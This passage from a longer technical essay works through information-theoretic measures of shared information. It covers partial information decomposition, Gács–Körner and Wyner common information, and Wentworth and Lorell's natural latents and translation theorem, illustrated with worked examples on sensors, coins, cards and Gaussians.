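| N1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| S | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| (N1, N2) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| (S, N1) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| (S, T) | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 5 | 9 | 0 | 6 |

Among the summaries with two bits of entropy, (S, T) has the largest sum and the smallest errors of both kinds. In section one it tied with (N1, N2) and (S, N1), because I(X;Λ) does not depend on how X is divided into parts. Daniel C. expects maximising the sum to be easier for a computer than working with the two conditions directly, but does not test this.

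The essay says the errors are smallest "exactly when" the sum is largest, given constraints on the entropy. This is correct if the constraint fixes the entropy at an exact value and Λ is a function of X. But the essay's proof uses an upper limit on the entropy for mediation and a lower limit for redundancy, and neither limit is enough by itself.

Suppose the sensors' summary may have up to five bits. The full copy has the largest sum, 9 bits, and zero mediation error. The summary (S, T) also has zero mediation error, but its sum is only 6 bits. So a summary can minimise the mediation error without maximising the sum.

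Conversely, the summary with the largest sum can be a worse mediator than another allowed summary. Suppose the parts are two independent fair bits, and only functions of them with at most 0.9 bits of entropy are allowed. These are the constant and the rules that single out one of the four states, such as "both bits are 1". This rule has an entropy of 0.81 bits and a sum of 0.62 bits, against zero for the constant. But conditioning on the rule makes the bits dependent, because if they are not both 1 and the first is 1, the second must be 0. The mediation error is therefore 0.19 bits for the rule and zero for the constant.

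This example also contradicts the essay's statement that the mediation error can only fall as the entropy rises. The constant has zero entropy and no error, the rule has more entropy and an error of 0.19 bits, and a copy of the first bit has a full bit of entropy and no error.

Maximising the sum can fail on redundancy when there is only a lower limit. If the sensors' summary must have at least one bit, the full copy again has the largest sum, but its redundancy errors total 6 bits, compared with zero for S.

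The equivalence fails for random summaries, even when the entropy is fixed. An unrelated coin that lands heads one time in four has the same entropy as the rule "both bits are 1". Its sum is zero because it carries no information about either bit, and its mediation error is zero because the two bits are still independent given the coin's result. The coin therefore has both a smaller sum and a smaller mediation error than the rule. The formula for the mediation error assumed I(X;Λ) = H(Λ), but I(X;Λ) is zero for the coin.

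The remaining result is exact and applies to functions of X with equal entropy. It helps compare candidate summaries of the same size, but it does not determine the right size. Because it concerns the sum of the redundancy errors, it can also hide a large error for one part, whereas a natural latent requires the error to be small for every part. For example, if nine of ten parts fully reveal a one-bit summary and the tenth reveals nothing about it, the errors have the same sum as if every part fell short by a tenth of a bit.

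### Information that no single part contains

Now let the summary of the two fair bits be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. As with the two coins and the lamp, the two bits together determine it, but neither alone gives any information about it. So I(X1;Λ) = I(X2;Λ) = 0, but I(X;Λ) = 1.

This kind of information is called synergy. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate it with an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Someone who intercepts only one letter learns nothing about the message, but someone who has both can read it.

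By the measures in this section, the exclusive-or of the two bits is as bad as a one-bit function can be. Its mutual informations with the bits sum to zero, its mediation error is 1 bit, and its redundancy errors sum to 2 bits. It "explains" −1 bit of total correlation, because the two bits are independent but become completely dependent once someone knows whether they match.

If CorEx starts with the exclusive-or as its summary, the first update destroys it. Seeing any single bit leaves the probability of Λ unchanged, so every factor p(λ|xi)/p(λ) in the update formula equals 1. The update therefore replaces the exclusive-or with a random value that doesn't depend on the bits.

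If we make the exclusive-or a third part, every pair of parts is independent, but the three together have 3 − 2 = 1 bit of total correlation. A summary that fully explains this one bit must determine all three parts, so it needs two bits and is a full copy of the original data.

### Partial information decomposition

In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), Williams and Beer proposed a way to separate synergy from information that the parts share. Partial information decomposition divides what two parts reveal about a third variable, here Λ, into four amounts. Redundant information, R, is available from either part. Unique information, U1 or U2, is available from only one of them. Synergistic information, Q, requires both. These amounts have to satisfy

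I(X1;Λ) = R + U1

I(X2;Λ) = R + U2

I(X1,X2;Λ) = R + U1 + U2 + Q

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives the correlation that Λ explains on the left and R − Q on the right. For two parts, CorEx's score is therefore redundancy minus synergy, which is zero when both are absent or when they cancel. Suppose two sensors share a bit S and each also has a private bit. A summary made of S and the exclusive-or of the private bits scores zero, even though S alone would explain all the dependence between the sensors.

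There are three equations for four unknowns, so ordinary mutual information does not always determine the division. For the exclusive-or, only one division is possible if all the amounts must be non-negative, because neither part alone has any information about Λ and the whole bit must be synergy. For the rule "both bits are 1", R can be anything from 0 to 0.31 bits, with Q always 0.19 bits larger than R, so choosing a value requires a definition of redundancy.

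Williams and Beer supplied a definition of redundancy, but Harder and colleagues objected in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) that it does not fully capture the concept. When the third variable is a pair of independent fair bits, the definition gives one bit of redundancy, and the equations then give one bit of synergy. Yet the two bits provide the same amount of information about different things. On Harder and colleagues' view, the redundancy is zero and each bit contributes one unique bit, which also satisfies the equations.

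Harder and colleagues turned this judgment into a requirement called the identity property. When the third variable is a copy of both parts, the redundancy must equal the mutual information between the parts. In *Reconsidering unique information* (2014), Rauh and colleagues then proved that for three or more parts, no definition can satisfy both the identity property and Williams and Beer's original requirements while keeping every amount non-negative.

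Their counterexample again uses the exclusive-or. The parts are two fair bits and their exclusive-or, and the third variable is a copy of all three. The first bit can be learned from the first part or from the other two parts together, so the decomposition records one bit as available from either source. The same is true of the second and third bits, which makes three bits in total, but the whole system has only two.

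Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best. Some researchers accept negative amounts and interpret them as misinformation. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the conflict does not depend on the identity property. Mutual information is never negative, obeys the chain rule, and stays the same when the values are relabeled, but no decomposition can have all three properties.

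In *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) argue that better definitions will not solve the problem, because the scheme of headings is inadequate. They construct two systems that have the same amount of information under every heading but different total mutual information. If they are right, a list of which groups of parts can recover which information leaves out how those pieces of information are related.

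The identity for explained correlation still holds, because it uses only mutual information. We can therefore calculate redundancy minus synergy exactly, but we have no agreed way to measure how much of each a summary contains.

### Emergent properties

Many ordinary abstractions raise the same difficulty as the exclusive-or. "This is a dog" is a useful summary of a very large collection of atoms, but the state of one atom, or the contents of one tiny region of space, hardly helps to distinguish a dog from a cat, because the information is in how the atoms are arranged. A score that adds up what each atom reveals will be close to zero for this summary, and also for a summary of a machine whose function depends on how all its components fit together. Lyu and colleagues mention that researchers have used partial information decomposition to formalise emergence in complex systems, where the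 behaviour of the whole is not visible in any one component.

One possible reply is that atoms are the wrong parts. A larger piece of the animal, such as a paw or a few cells containing its DNA, can be enough to identify the species. Grouping small parts into larger ones can turn synergy into redundancy, as a small example shows. Let P, Q and S be independent fair bits, and let there be four parts:

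- P
- the exclusive-or of P and S
- Q
- the exclusive-or of Q and S

No single part gives any information about S, and S explains −1 bit of the dependence among the four parts. But if we group the first two parts into one chunk and the last two into another, each chunk determines S, and the chunks are independent given S. S then explains all the dependence between the chunks.

The reply works only with a suitable grouping. If we put P and Q in one chunk and the two exclusive-ors in another, neither chunk reveals anything about S. The chunks still share one bit, which is whether P and Q match, and a method that looks for shared information will find that bit instead of S. For a dog, nearby atoms are an obvious choice of chunk, but a precisely engineered machine may have no small chunk that reveals what the whole is doing.

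The parts can also be complete snapshots of the machine at different times. If the machine keeps doing the same thing for a while, any one snapshot is enough to tell what it is doing. That information is then redundant across the snapshots, although it is synergistic across the components. This still doesn't explain how someone can recognise the machine from a single snapshot, as people seem to do with dogs.

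## Two measures of what variables share, with mutual information between them

A summary Λ of the information two parts share has to be a variable, but their mutual information is only a number of bits and doesn't identify a variable that contains them. For example, a coin flip and a written record of it that is wrong one time in ten have 0.531 bits of mutual information. The flip and the record each have one bit of entropy, and it isn't clear which 0.531-bit variable they share, or whether there is one.

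For some pairs, the shared variable is obvious. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, imagine one set of pictures of airplanes against a blue sky and another of unicorns against a blue sky. Intuitively, the common information is the number of bits needed to describe the sky. The shared variable is just as clear for two of the three sensors. They share the light and the door, (S, T), whose 2 bits of entropy equal the mutual information.

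In *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information*, Banerjee and Griffith (2015) trace the general problem to a little-known note by Shannon. He treated two variables as the same piece of information if each determines the other, and ranked one piece above another if the first determines the second. For any two pieces, there is a largest piece that each determines on its own, which Shannon called their common information. Mutual information does not correspond to any piece in this ranking.

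In the 1970s information theorists proposed two measures of shared information that each yield a variable. Gács and Körner (1973) looked for the largest variable that each of two parts determines on its own, and Wyner (1975) looked for the smallest variable that explains the dependence between the parts.

### The largest variable that both parts determine

The Gács–Körner common information of X1 and X2 is the largest entropy that f(X1) can have, where f and g are functions such that f(X1) = g(X2) with probability 1. Someone who sees only X1 and someone who sees only X2 can therefore compute the same value without communicating.

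We can find this variable using a graph that has one point for each possible value of X1, one for each possible value of X2, and a line between two points whenever the two values can occur together. A connected component is a set of points that can all be reached from one another along the lines, with no lines leading out of the set. The functions f and g must give the same value at both ends of every line, so they are constant on each component. The most detailed variable that both people can compute is therefore which component contains the observed values, and its entropy is the Gács–Körner common information.

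An example from Banerjee and Griffith can be put in terms of cards. One of four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4, lies face down. Alice's clue identifies the card if it is 2 or 3 but does not distinguish 1 from 4. Bob's clue identifies the card if it is 3 or 4 but does not distinguish 1 from 2. The graph has one line for each card. The lines for cards 1, 2 and 4 form one component and the line for card 3 forms another, so Alice and Bob can agree only on whether the card is 3. That variable has 0.811 bits of entropy, less than the 1 bit of mutual information between their clues.

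Suppose the card is 2. Alice and Bob both know it is 1 or 2. But Bob does not know that Alice knows this, because as far as he can tell the card could be 1, and then Alice could not rule out 4. Banerjee and Griffith point out the link to common knowledge, Robert Aumann's term for what everybody knows, everybody knows that everybody knows, and so on.

Gács and Körner proved that the two people cannot extract more matching bits per draw by using many independent draws of the pair and accepting a small risk of disagreement, if that risk has to shrink to zero as the number of draws grows. The original proof needed deep theorems about random processes. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) gives a proof of about two pages.

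The resampling procedure in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* leads to the same variable. With two parts, it amounts to a random walk along the lines of the graph, which Yu and Tan use to compute the measure. After enough steps, the walk's position depends on its starting point only through the component, so the information that remains after resampling is the Gács–Körner common information.

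### The smallest variable that explains the dependence

Wyner began with pairs like the sensors, in which each part consists of a common segment and a private segment, and all the segments are independent. *Common Information and Non-Interactive Correlation Distillation* (Tan, 2021) reproduces the first page of Wyner's paper, where he considers the rate at which two people can extract matching bits and says that this rate does not work as a measure for pairs in general. He asked instead how far one can represent any pair by a common segment and two private ones.

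The common segment is a summary Λ that satisfies mediation, which means that X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. The Wyner common information is the minimum of I(X1,X2;Λ) over all such summaries. Λ need not be a function of X1 and X2, just as the unknown bias of a die is not a function of two of its rolls.

A copy of X1 is always a summary of this kind, because it leaves no uncertainty about X1. A copy of X2 works for the same reason, so the Wyner common information is never larger than the entropy of either part. A minimal sufficient statistic of X1 for X2 also works, and is usually smaller than a copy of X1.

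Wyner gave his measure two practical meanings. In the first, two separate machines have to produce X1 and X2 with the right joint probabilities. Each machine can make its own random choices, and both receive the same string of random bits. The Wyner common information is the length per draw of the shortest shared string that works over many draws. To imitate two of the sensors, the string has to supply S and T, and each machine can generate its own noise. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) describes the measure as the resources needed to generate correlated variables.

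The second meaning involves a sender and two listeners, one of whom must recover X1 and the other X2. The sender has a common channel that both listeners receive and a private channel to each. The total number of bits sent over the three channels cannot be less than H(X1,X2), and the Wyner common information is the smallest common transmission that achieves this total. In the same setup, the Gács–Körner measure is the largest common transmission for which neither listener receives more bits than their own variable requires.

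### Why mutual information lies between them

Both inequalities follow from the chain rule. For any summary Λ, we can expand the information that X1 has about the pair (X2, Λ) in two orders:

I(X1;X2) + I(X1;Λ|X2) = I(X1;Λ) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

The chain rule also gives I(X1,X2;Λ) = I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ|X1). Solving the first equation for I(X1;Λ) and substituting it into the second gives

I(X1,X2;Λ) = I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(X1;Λ|X2) + I(X2;Λ|X1)

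The subtracted term is the dependence that Λ leaves unexplained. Each of the last two terms is the information that one part adds about Λ when the other is known.

1. Suppose both parts determine Λ. Then the last two terms are zero and the left side is H(Λ), so H(Λ) cannot exceed I(X1;X2). This holds for the largest such variable too.
2. Suppose instead that the parts are independent given Λ. Then the subtracted term is zero, so I(X1,X2;Λ) is at least I(X1;X2). This holds for the smallest such summary too.

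Therefore

Gács–Körner common information ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ Wyner common information

The identity also gives the size of each gap. The left gap is the dependence that remains between the parts within each component of the graph. The right gap is the information that the best mediating summary shares with one part but not the other, summed over both parts.

### Three noisy pairs

The table includes the cards and an exact copy of a fair bit for comparison. All amounts are in bits.

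| Pair | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair bit and an exact copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A fair bit and a copy, replaced 1% of the time | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| A fair bit and a copy, flipped 10% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Two Gaussians with correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0.737 | 1.585 |
| Alice's and Bob's clues about the card | 0.811 | 1 | 1.311 |

In the second row, an independent fair bit replaces the copy one time in a hundred. Half of these replacements match the original, so the two bits differ one time in 200, and the mutual information is 1 − H₂(0.005) = 0.955 bits. With an exact copy, the graph has one line joining the two 0s and another joining the two 1s. The replacements add lines from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0, which merge the two components into one, so the Gács–Körner measure falls from 1 bit to zero.

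Even with a thousand such pairs, two people can't average out the errors and be sure of agreeing on a single bit. Yu and Tan explain that the Gács–Körner measure is positive exactly when the maximal correlation, the highest correlation between any function of X1 and any function of X2, is 1. For this pair it is 0.99, and it stays at 0.99 however many independent draws people have. If each person computes a fair bit, the bits therefore match at most 99.5% of the time, which the two people can already achieve by reading off the first pair.

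With a 10% flip rate, the best mediating summary is a hidden fair coin. Each part is a noisy copy of this coin with its own independent errors, and the error rate a has to satisfy 2a(1 − a) = 0.1, so that the two copies differ one time in ten. This gives a = 5.3%. For any flip rate p below one half, Wyner showed that

Wyner common information = 1 + H₂(p) − 2·H₂(a), where a = (1 − √(1 − 2p))/2

The hidden coin carries less information about the parts than a copy of X1, which would also mediate but carries a full bit. Someone who sees both parts cannot always tell how the hidden coin landed, because either result is equally likely when the parts disagree.

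The example of the two listeners shows how the measures differ. Describing both bits takes at least 1.469 bits per draw. One way to achieve this minimum is to send 0.873 bits about the hidden coin to both listeners and 0.298 bits privately to each. Each listener then receives 1.171 bits to learn a variable with only one bit of entropy. If neither may receive more than one bit, nothing useful can go over the common channel, and the sender has to send the two bits separately, for a total of 2 bits.

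For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ between 0 and 1,

I(X1;X2) = ½ log₂ (1/(1 − ρ²))

Wyner common information = ½ log₂ ((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

*Wyner's Common Information* (Xu, Liu and Chen, 2013) extended Wyner's definition to continuous variables and to more than two variables, and Yu and Tan credit it with the second formula. For two Gaussian variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the best summary is a third Gaussian variable, Λ, with the same mean and variance. Each variable is then Xi = √ρ·Λ + √(1 − ρ)·Ni, where N1 and N2 are independent noise. At a correlation of 0.8, Λ accounts for 80% of the variance of each variable. Explaining the dependence takes 1.585 bits, more than twice the mutual information of 0.737 bits.

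The gap between the two formulas is log₂(1 + ρ), so it grows with the correlation and approaches one bit. At a correlation of 0.99, the mutual information is 2.83 bits and the Wyner measure is 3.82. The Gács–Körner measure is still zero, because the maximal correlation of two Gaussians is no higher than their ordinary correlation.

The card example shows that all three measures can be positive and different. A summary that makes the two clues independent must record whether the card is 3 and sort the other cards into two groups, "1 or 2" and "1 or 4", with a coin flip deciding the group for card 1. Bob's clue is always the same within the first group, and Alice's is always the same within the second, so no dependence remains. The grouping adds half a bit to the 0.811 bits.

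### When all three agree

If the component of the graph explains all the dependence between the parts, it is both the largest variable that each part determines and a mediating summary, and all three measures are equal. If the graph has only one component, this happens only when the parts are independent, and all three measures are then zero.

Equality on one side also forces equality on the other, though this is less obvious. If the Wyner measure equals the mutual information, the last two terms of the identity are zero for the best summary, so X1 alone, X2 alone and the pair all give the same forecast for Λ. This forecast therefore stays the same along every line of the graph, as it did along the chain in the Telephone Theorem. Knowing the component then gives all the information the parts carry about Λ, so the Wyner measure cannot exceed the Gács–Körner measure. Ahlswede and Körner (2006),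 in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, call this result "somewhat surprising".

When the parts are dependent, the measures agree only if some pairs of values have a probability of exactly zero and the parts are exactly independent within each component. Almost any small change to the probabilities breaks one of these conditions. If one of two sensors misreads the light once in a million times, the mutual information falls by about 0.00002 bits, but the Gács–Körner measure falls from 2 bits to 1, because the sensors are now certain to agree only about the door. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) states formally that the Wyner measure is a continuous function of the joint probabilities and the Gács–Körner measure is discontinuous.

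*Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) proves that replacing each part with a sufficient statistic for the other leaves both measures unchanged, so the sensors' private noise bits N1 and N2 don't affect them. Errors in the shared bits do, and real measurements nearly always have such errors. No finite sample can distinguish an impossible combination of values from an extremely rare one, so data alone cannot establish that a pair has any Gács–Körner common information.

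### What "capturing all of it" can mean

Wyner believed he had found the right measure of common information. Ahlswede and Körner disagreed in a 1974 manuscript, which they published decades later. They conceded that the Gács–Körner measure may look unsatisfactory, since it depends only on which combinations have zero probability. But they thought that nothing called common information should exceed the mutual information, and proposed calling Wyner's quantity "indecomposable entropy" instead. They considered the search for one right measure meaningless, because the answer depends on who encodes what and who has to decode it.

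For a summary, "all the shared information" can likewise mean everything that can be extracted from either part alone, or everything needed to explain the dependence between the parts. For the coin and the record, a summary that captures all the shared information in the first sense is a constant, while one that does so in the second sense carries at least 0.873 bits. A summary with exactly 0.531 bits about the pair matches the mutual information but meets neither requirement. It isn't a constant, so the coin and the record can't each determine it on their own, and it carries too few bits to explain all the dependence.

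Adding parts can widen the gap between the two measures but never narrow it. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* notes that an added part can never raise the Gács–Körner measure or lower the Wyner measure. If a fourth sensor cannot detect the door, the information that one can extract from every sensor falls from 2 bits to 1, but explaining the dependence among the first three still takes both bits. For Gaussians, the hidden variable behind two parts with correlation 0.8 carries 1.585 bits about them. The same variable behind ten such parts carries 2.68 bits, because ten noisy readings determine it more precisely than two.

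A summary can also fall slightly short of both requirements. Csirmaz starts his proof from the three amounts in the identity above: the dependence that Λ leaves unexplained, and the information that each part adds about Λ for someone who has the other. The triples of numbers from all possible Λ form what information theorists call the tension region of the pair. The Gács–Körner measure comes from the summaries for which the last two numbers are zero, and the Wyner measure from those for which the first is zero. All three can be zero together only if the two measures agree. For any other pair, the three numbers cannot all come arbitrarily close to zero, so the total shortfall of every summary is at least some positive amount that depends on the pair.

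## Natural latents: a summary recoverable from each part that explains their dependence

Either part alone determines the Gács–Körner variable, and the parts are independent given Wyner's summary. For the few pairs on which the two measures agree, a single variable has both properties. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent, and they also use the term for variables that have both properties only approximately.

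Wentworth and Lorell are motivated by the problem of translation. Two people can make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, a problem they associate with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them with a large neural network. Yet translation between people usually works, and babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions under which Alice can be certain that her summary is a function of Bob's without knowing what his is.

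### Mediation and redundancy

As before, mediation means that the parts are independent given Λ. For two parts, the mediation error TC(X|Λ) is I(X1;X2|Λ).

Redundancy means that one can recover Λ from any single part:

H(Λ|Xi) ≤ ε for every part Xi

where ε is the largest redundancy error allowed, and zero in the exact case. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly redundant, because almost any small patch of the bicycle reveals it.

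A natural latent satisfies both conditions. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* describes it as capturing "all and only" the shared information, "all" because of mediation and "only" because of redundancy. The essay's example is a field of short red tulips and tall yellow sunflowers. Height and colour are correlated across the whole field, but not within either species. The species therefore explains the dependence, and either measurement is enough to identify the species.

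For the three sensors, (S, T) is an exact natural latent. S alone does not satisfy the mediation condition, and a full copy of the readings does not satisfy the redundancy condition.

There is also a weaker form of redundancy, which for two parts is

I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X1|X2) ≤ ε

This means someone who has one part learns almost nothing more about Λ from the other. These two amounts and the mediation error are the three amounts in Csirmaz's proof. The strict form implies the weaker one, because X2 cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ than X1 leaves.

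The converse fails because, as *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* points out, one can append random noise to a natural latent without violating the weaker form. For example, if we add an unrelated coin flip C to (S, T), the strict error is 1 bit for each sensor, because no sensor reveals C. The weaker errors are still zero, because a second sensor reveals nothing about C either.

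A commenter on that essay gives a less artificial example, in which a foggy mirror and goose pimples both depend on the temperature. Someone who has looked at the mirror learns little more about the temperature from their skin, but still does not know it exactly. Another commenter adds that this works only if the mirror fogs and the skin prickles at about the same temperature. Under the strict form, the summary would have to be coarser than the exact temperature, such as whether the temperature is above or below that threshold.

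### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if one summary Λ mediates between the parts and another summary Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell picture Λ as a pipe between X1 and X2. Any information found at both ends must have gone through the pipe, so Λ contains it too.

In the exact case, the proof starts from redundancy, which means that Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. Given any value of Λ, the parts are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. But they are also always equal, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Each value of Λ therefore determines the value of Λ′.

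With errors, the proof needs only the chain rule:

1. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ into what X1 would remove and what it would leave: H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1,Λ).
2. The amount left over is at most H(Λ′|X1), because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average.
3. The amount removed can only grow if we add X2 to Λ′. It is therefore at most I(X2,Λ′;X1|Λ), which equals I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|X2,Λ).
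4. The last of these terms is at most H(Λ′|X2), because X1 cannot reveal more about Λ′ than the uncertainty that X2 leaves.

Adding up gives

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2)

Once the mediator is known, the remaining uncertainty about the redundant variable is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. With more than two parts, the same argument applies to any two of them, because the dependence between two parts never exceeds the total dependence among all the parts.

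The weaker form of redundancy supports only a weaker conclusion. A mediator need not determine the coin flip C in (S, T, C), because C is unrelated to the sensors. At most, it follows that someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about Λ′ from the parts, and even this requires an extra assumption. To see why, suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, Λ is an unrelated coin flip, and Λ′ is the exclusive-or of Λ and X1. The parts are independent given Λ, and without Λ they give no information about Λ′, so mediation and the weaker redundancy both hold exactly. Yet someone who knows Λ can work out Λ′ from X1.

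To exclude such side channels, Wentworth and Lorell replace the natural latent with a fresh draw from its distribution given X. The copy has the same relation to the parts and no other connection to anything. An earlier version of their paper used the weaker form, and they later called that version mediocre because an "ugly and confusing caveat" applied to everything in it. The strict form doesn't need the extra assumption because the proof above never uses the relation between Λ and Λ′.

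### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable

Three corollaries follow. A natural latent is redundant, so every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It is also a mediator, so it determines every other redundant variable, which makes it the largest redundant variable. If two variables are natural latents of the same parts, each determines the other, so they differ only in how we label their values. If all their errors are at most ε, the uncertainty about one given the other is at most 3ε.

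For the sensors, a copy of X1 and the triple (S, T, N3) are both mediators, and each determines (S, T). The redundant variables are functions of (S, T), such as the light, the door, or whether S equals T.

The identity behind the two measures of common information also gives the size of a natural latent. The information that a summary holds about the parts differs from I(X1;X2) only through the mediation error and the two weaker redundancy errors. If these errors are small, the summary holds almost exactly I(X1;X2) bits, so mutual information is the size of an actual variable, unlike in the example of the coin and its unreliable record. However, a summary can have this size without being a natural latent. For two sensors, the noise (N1, N2) also holds exactly 2 bits, because its mediation error of 2 bits cancels two redundancy errors of 1 bit each.

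An exact natural latent exists if and only if X1 and X2 are independent given the value of a constraint f1(X1) = f2(X2). The Telephone Theorem uses the same kind of constraint, but here it must also explain all the dependence between X1 and X2. *A Visual Guide* draws the joint probabilities of two variables with ten values each as a ten-by-ten grid. In its basic example, the possible pairs fill two five-by-five blocks, and the natural latent is the one bit that identifies the pair's block. The probabilities within a block can be uneven, as long as the two variables are independent there. Reordering the rows and columns can hide the blocks, but it doesn't change the natural latent.

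### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell test the error bound on a coin whose bias, Λ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times to get a first batch, X1, and another 1,000 times to get a second, X2. She takes the median of each batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median. The second batch usually has the same median, except when the bias is close to one half. Wentworth and Lorell calculate the redundancy error by working out how uncertain the first batch's median is for each possible number of heads in the second batch, then averaging. The result is 0.058 bits.

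A rough estimate gives a similar result. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is substantially uncertain only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This happens with probability about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit.

The theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, by the mediation error plus two redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell use the larger redundancy error for both batches, which gives 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. They leave halving this bound as an exercise. In the inequality above, the first batch contributes zero, so the bound is 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

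*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low uncertainty of this kind means that one can compute the variable correctly with high probability. It does, because when the uncertainty is H bits, the best guess is right with probability at least 2^(−H). For 0.058 bits, that is at least 96%.

Neither variable in this example is a natural latent of the two batches to high precision. The batches share about 3.9 bits, and the median leaves about 2.9 of them unexplained. The bias explains all of the shared information, but no finite number of flips determines its exact value, so it fails the strict form of redundancy. Under the weaker form, its error is about half a bit, because doubling the number of flips always narrows the estimate by about the same factor. The error stays at about half a bit for longer batches, but they share more information, so the error becomes a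 smaller fraction of the total. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from one batch but leaves some dependence unexplained.

### The translation theorem

Alice and Bob each have a probability model with hidden variables of its own. The theorem assumes the following:

1. They divide some of their observations into the same two parts, X1 and X2.
2. They assign the same probability to every combination of values of X1 and X2. They may disagree about everything else.
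3. Alice's summary Λ_A makes X1 and X2 independent in her model, and Bob's summary Λ_B does so in his.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whatever mediator Bob uses, if and only if Λ_A is a natural latent.

The "if" half follows from the mediator theorem, since Λ_A is redundant and Λ_B is a mediator. For the "only if" half, suppose Bob uses X1 as his summary, which is allowed because a copy of either part always mediates. For Alice's guarantee to hold, Λ_A must then be a function of X1. Bob could also use X2, so Λ_A must be a function of X2 as well, and is therefore redundant.

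The theorem also has an approximate version. If Alice's redundancy errors are at most ε and Bob's mediation error is at most δ, her uncertainty about translating his summary into hers is at most δ + 2ε. Conversely, if she can guarantee at most ε bits of uncertainty for every mediator, her redundancy errors are at most ε. The paper still assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly on the probabilities of X1 and X2.

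*A Visual Guide* illustrates the translation with the flowers. Alice sorts them into tulips and sunflowers, and Bob sorts them into "snarks" and "boojums", using slightly different limits on height and colour. If both sets of categories explain the dependence between height and colour, a snark is a tulip, up to a small error.

Translation between summaries can fail when there is no natural latent, as with the coin and its unreliable record. Suppose Alice uses Wyner's hidden coin as her summary and Bob uses the coin itself. Both summaries explain all the dependence between the coin and the record, and Alice and Bob make the same predictions. But given Bob's summary, Alice's hidden coin still has 0.298 bits of uncertainty, so she cannot reliably translate his summary into hers.

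The "only if" half requires exactly two parts. With three or more, a copy of one part usually does not explain the dependence among the others, so Bob has to copy all the parts but one. Alice's summary then only has to be recoverable from each set that leaves out one part. For example, if the parts are two fair bits and their exclusive-or, every mediator determines all three bits. A full copy of the bits is therefore always translatable, even though no single bit determines it.

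Wentworth and Lorell suggest several uses for the result. People who want to understand each other can attach their words to natural latents, though they still have to work out which words go with which parts of the world. Scientists can try to use natural latents as concepts that will survive a change of theory. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory explains all the dependence between them, the new theory's variables must determine any natural latent that the old theory used. For example, one would hope that the variables of general relativity determine the natural latents used in Newtonian gravity.

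### Gas, dice and slow variables

For a gas at equilibrium, temperature is an approximate natural latent between distant chunks. Whether the temperature is above 50°C is also redundant, but it explains too little of the dependence between chunks to be a mediator. The complete history of the gas between two chunks is a mediator, but it contains too much information to be redundant. As the theorem requires, this history determines the temperature, and the temperature determines whether it is above 50°C. Wentworth and Lorell base this example on physical intuition and do not calculate the approximation errors.

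When a die of unknown bias is rolled 1,000 times, the rolls are independent given the bias. Wentworth and Lorell say that redundancy holds because any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias. This is the weaker form of redundancy for many parts, in which each part adds almost nothing to what the others reveal about the latent. The strict form fails because it would require a single roll to reveal the bias.

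Wentworth and Lorell warn that replacing the unknown bias with the observed frequencies breaks both conditions. Someone who knows the exact frequencies and 999 of the 1,000 rolls can work out the last one from which outcome is missing. If the die is replaced by a coin, then for someone who has 999 of the 1,000 flips, the remaining flip adds only about 0.0007 bits about the bias but about 0.72 bits about the exact number of heads. The flips are also no longer independent given that number, which leaves a mediation error of nearly 5 bits. Drawing a value for the bias from its probability distribution given all the flips avoids these problems. The random error in this draw hides the exact count, so it cannot be removed by rounding.

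The proven error bound for the weaker form grows with the number of parts, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as two parts. Each half then gives a good estimate of the bias. But the half-bit limit for the coin becomes about five times larger here, because a six-sided die has five free probabilities, so the natural latent can only be the bias to limited precision.

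The last example is a Markov chain with a slow variable. Suppose one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over T steps, while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The slow component is then an approximate natural latent between the initial state and the state T steps later.

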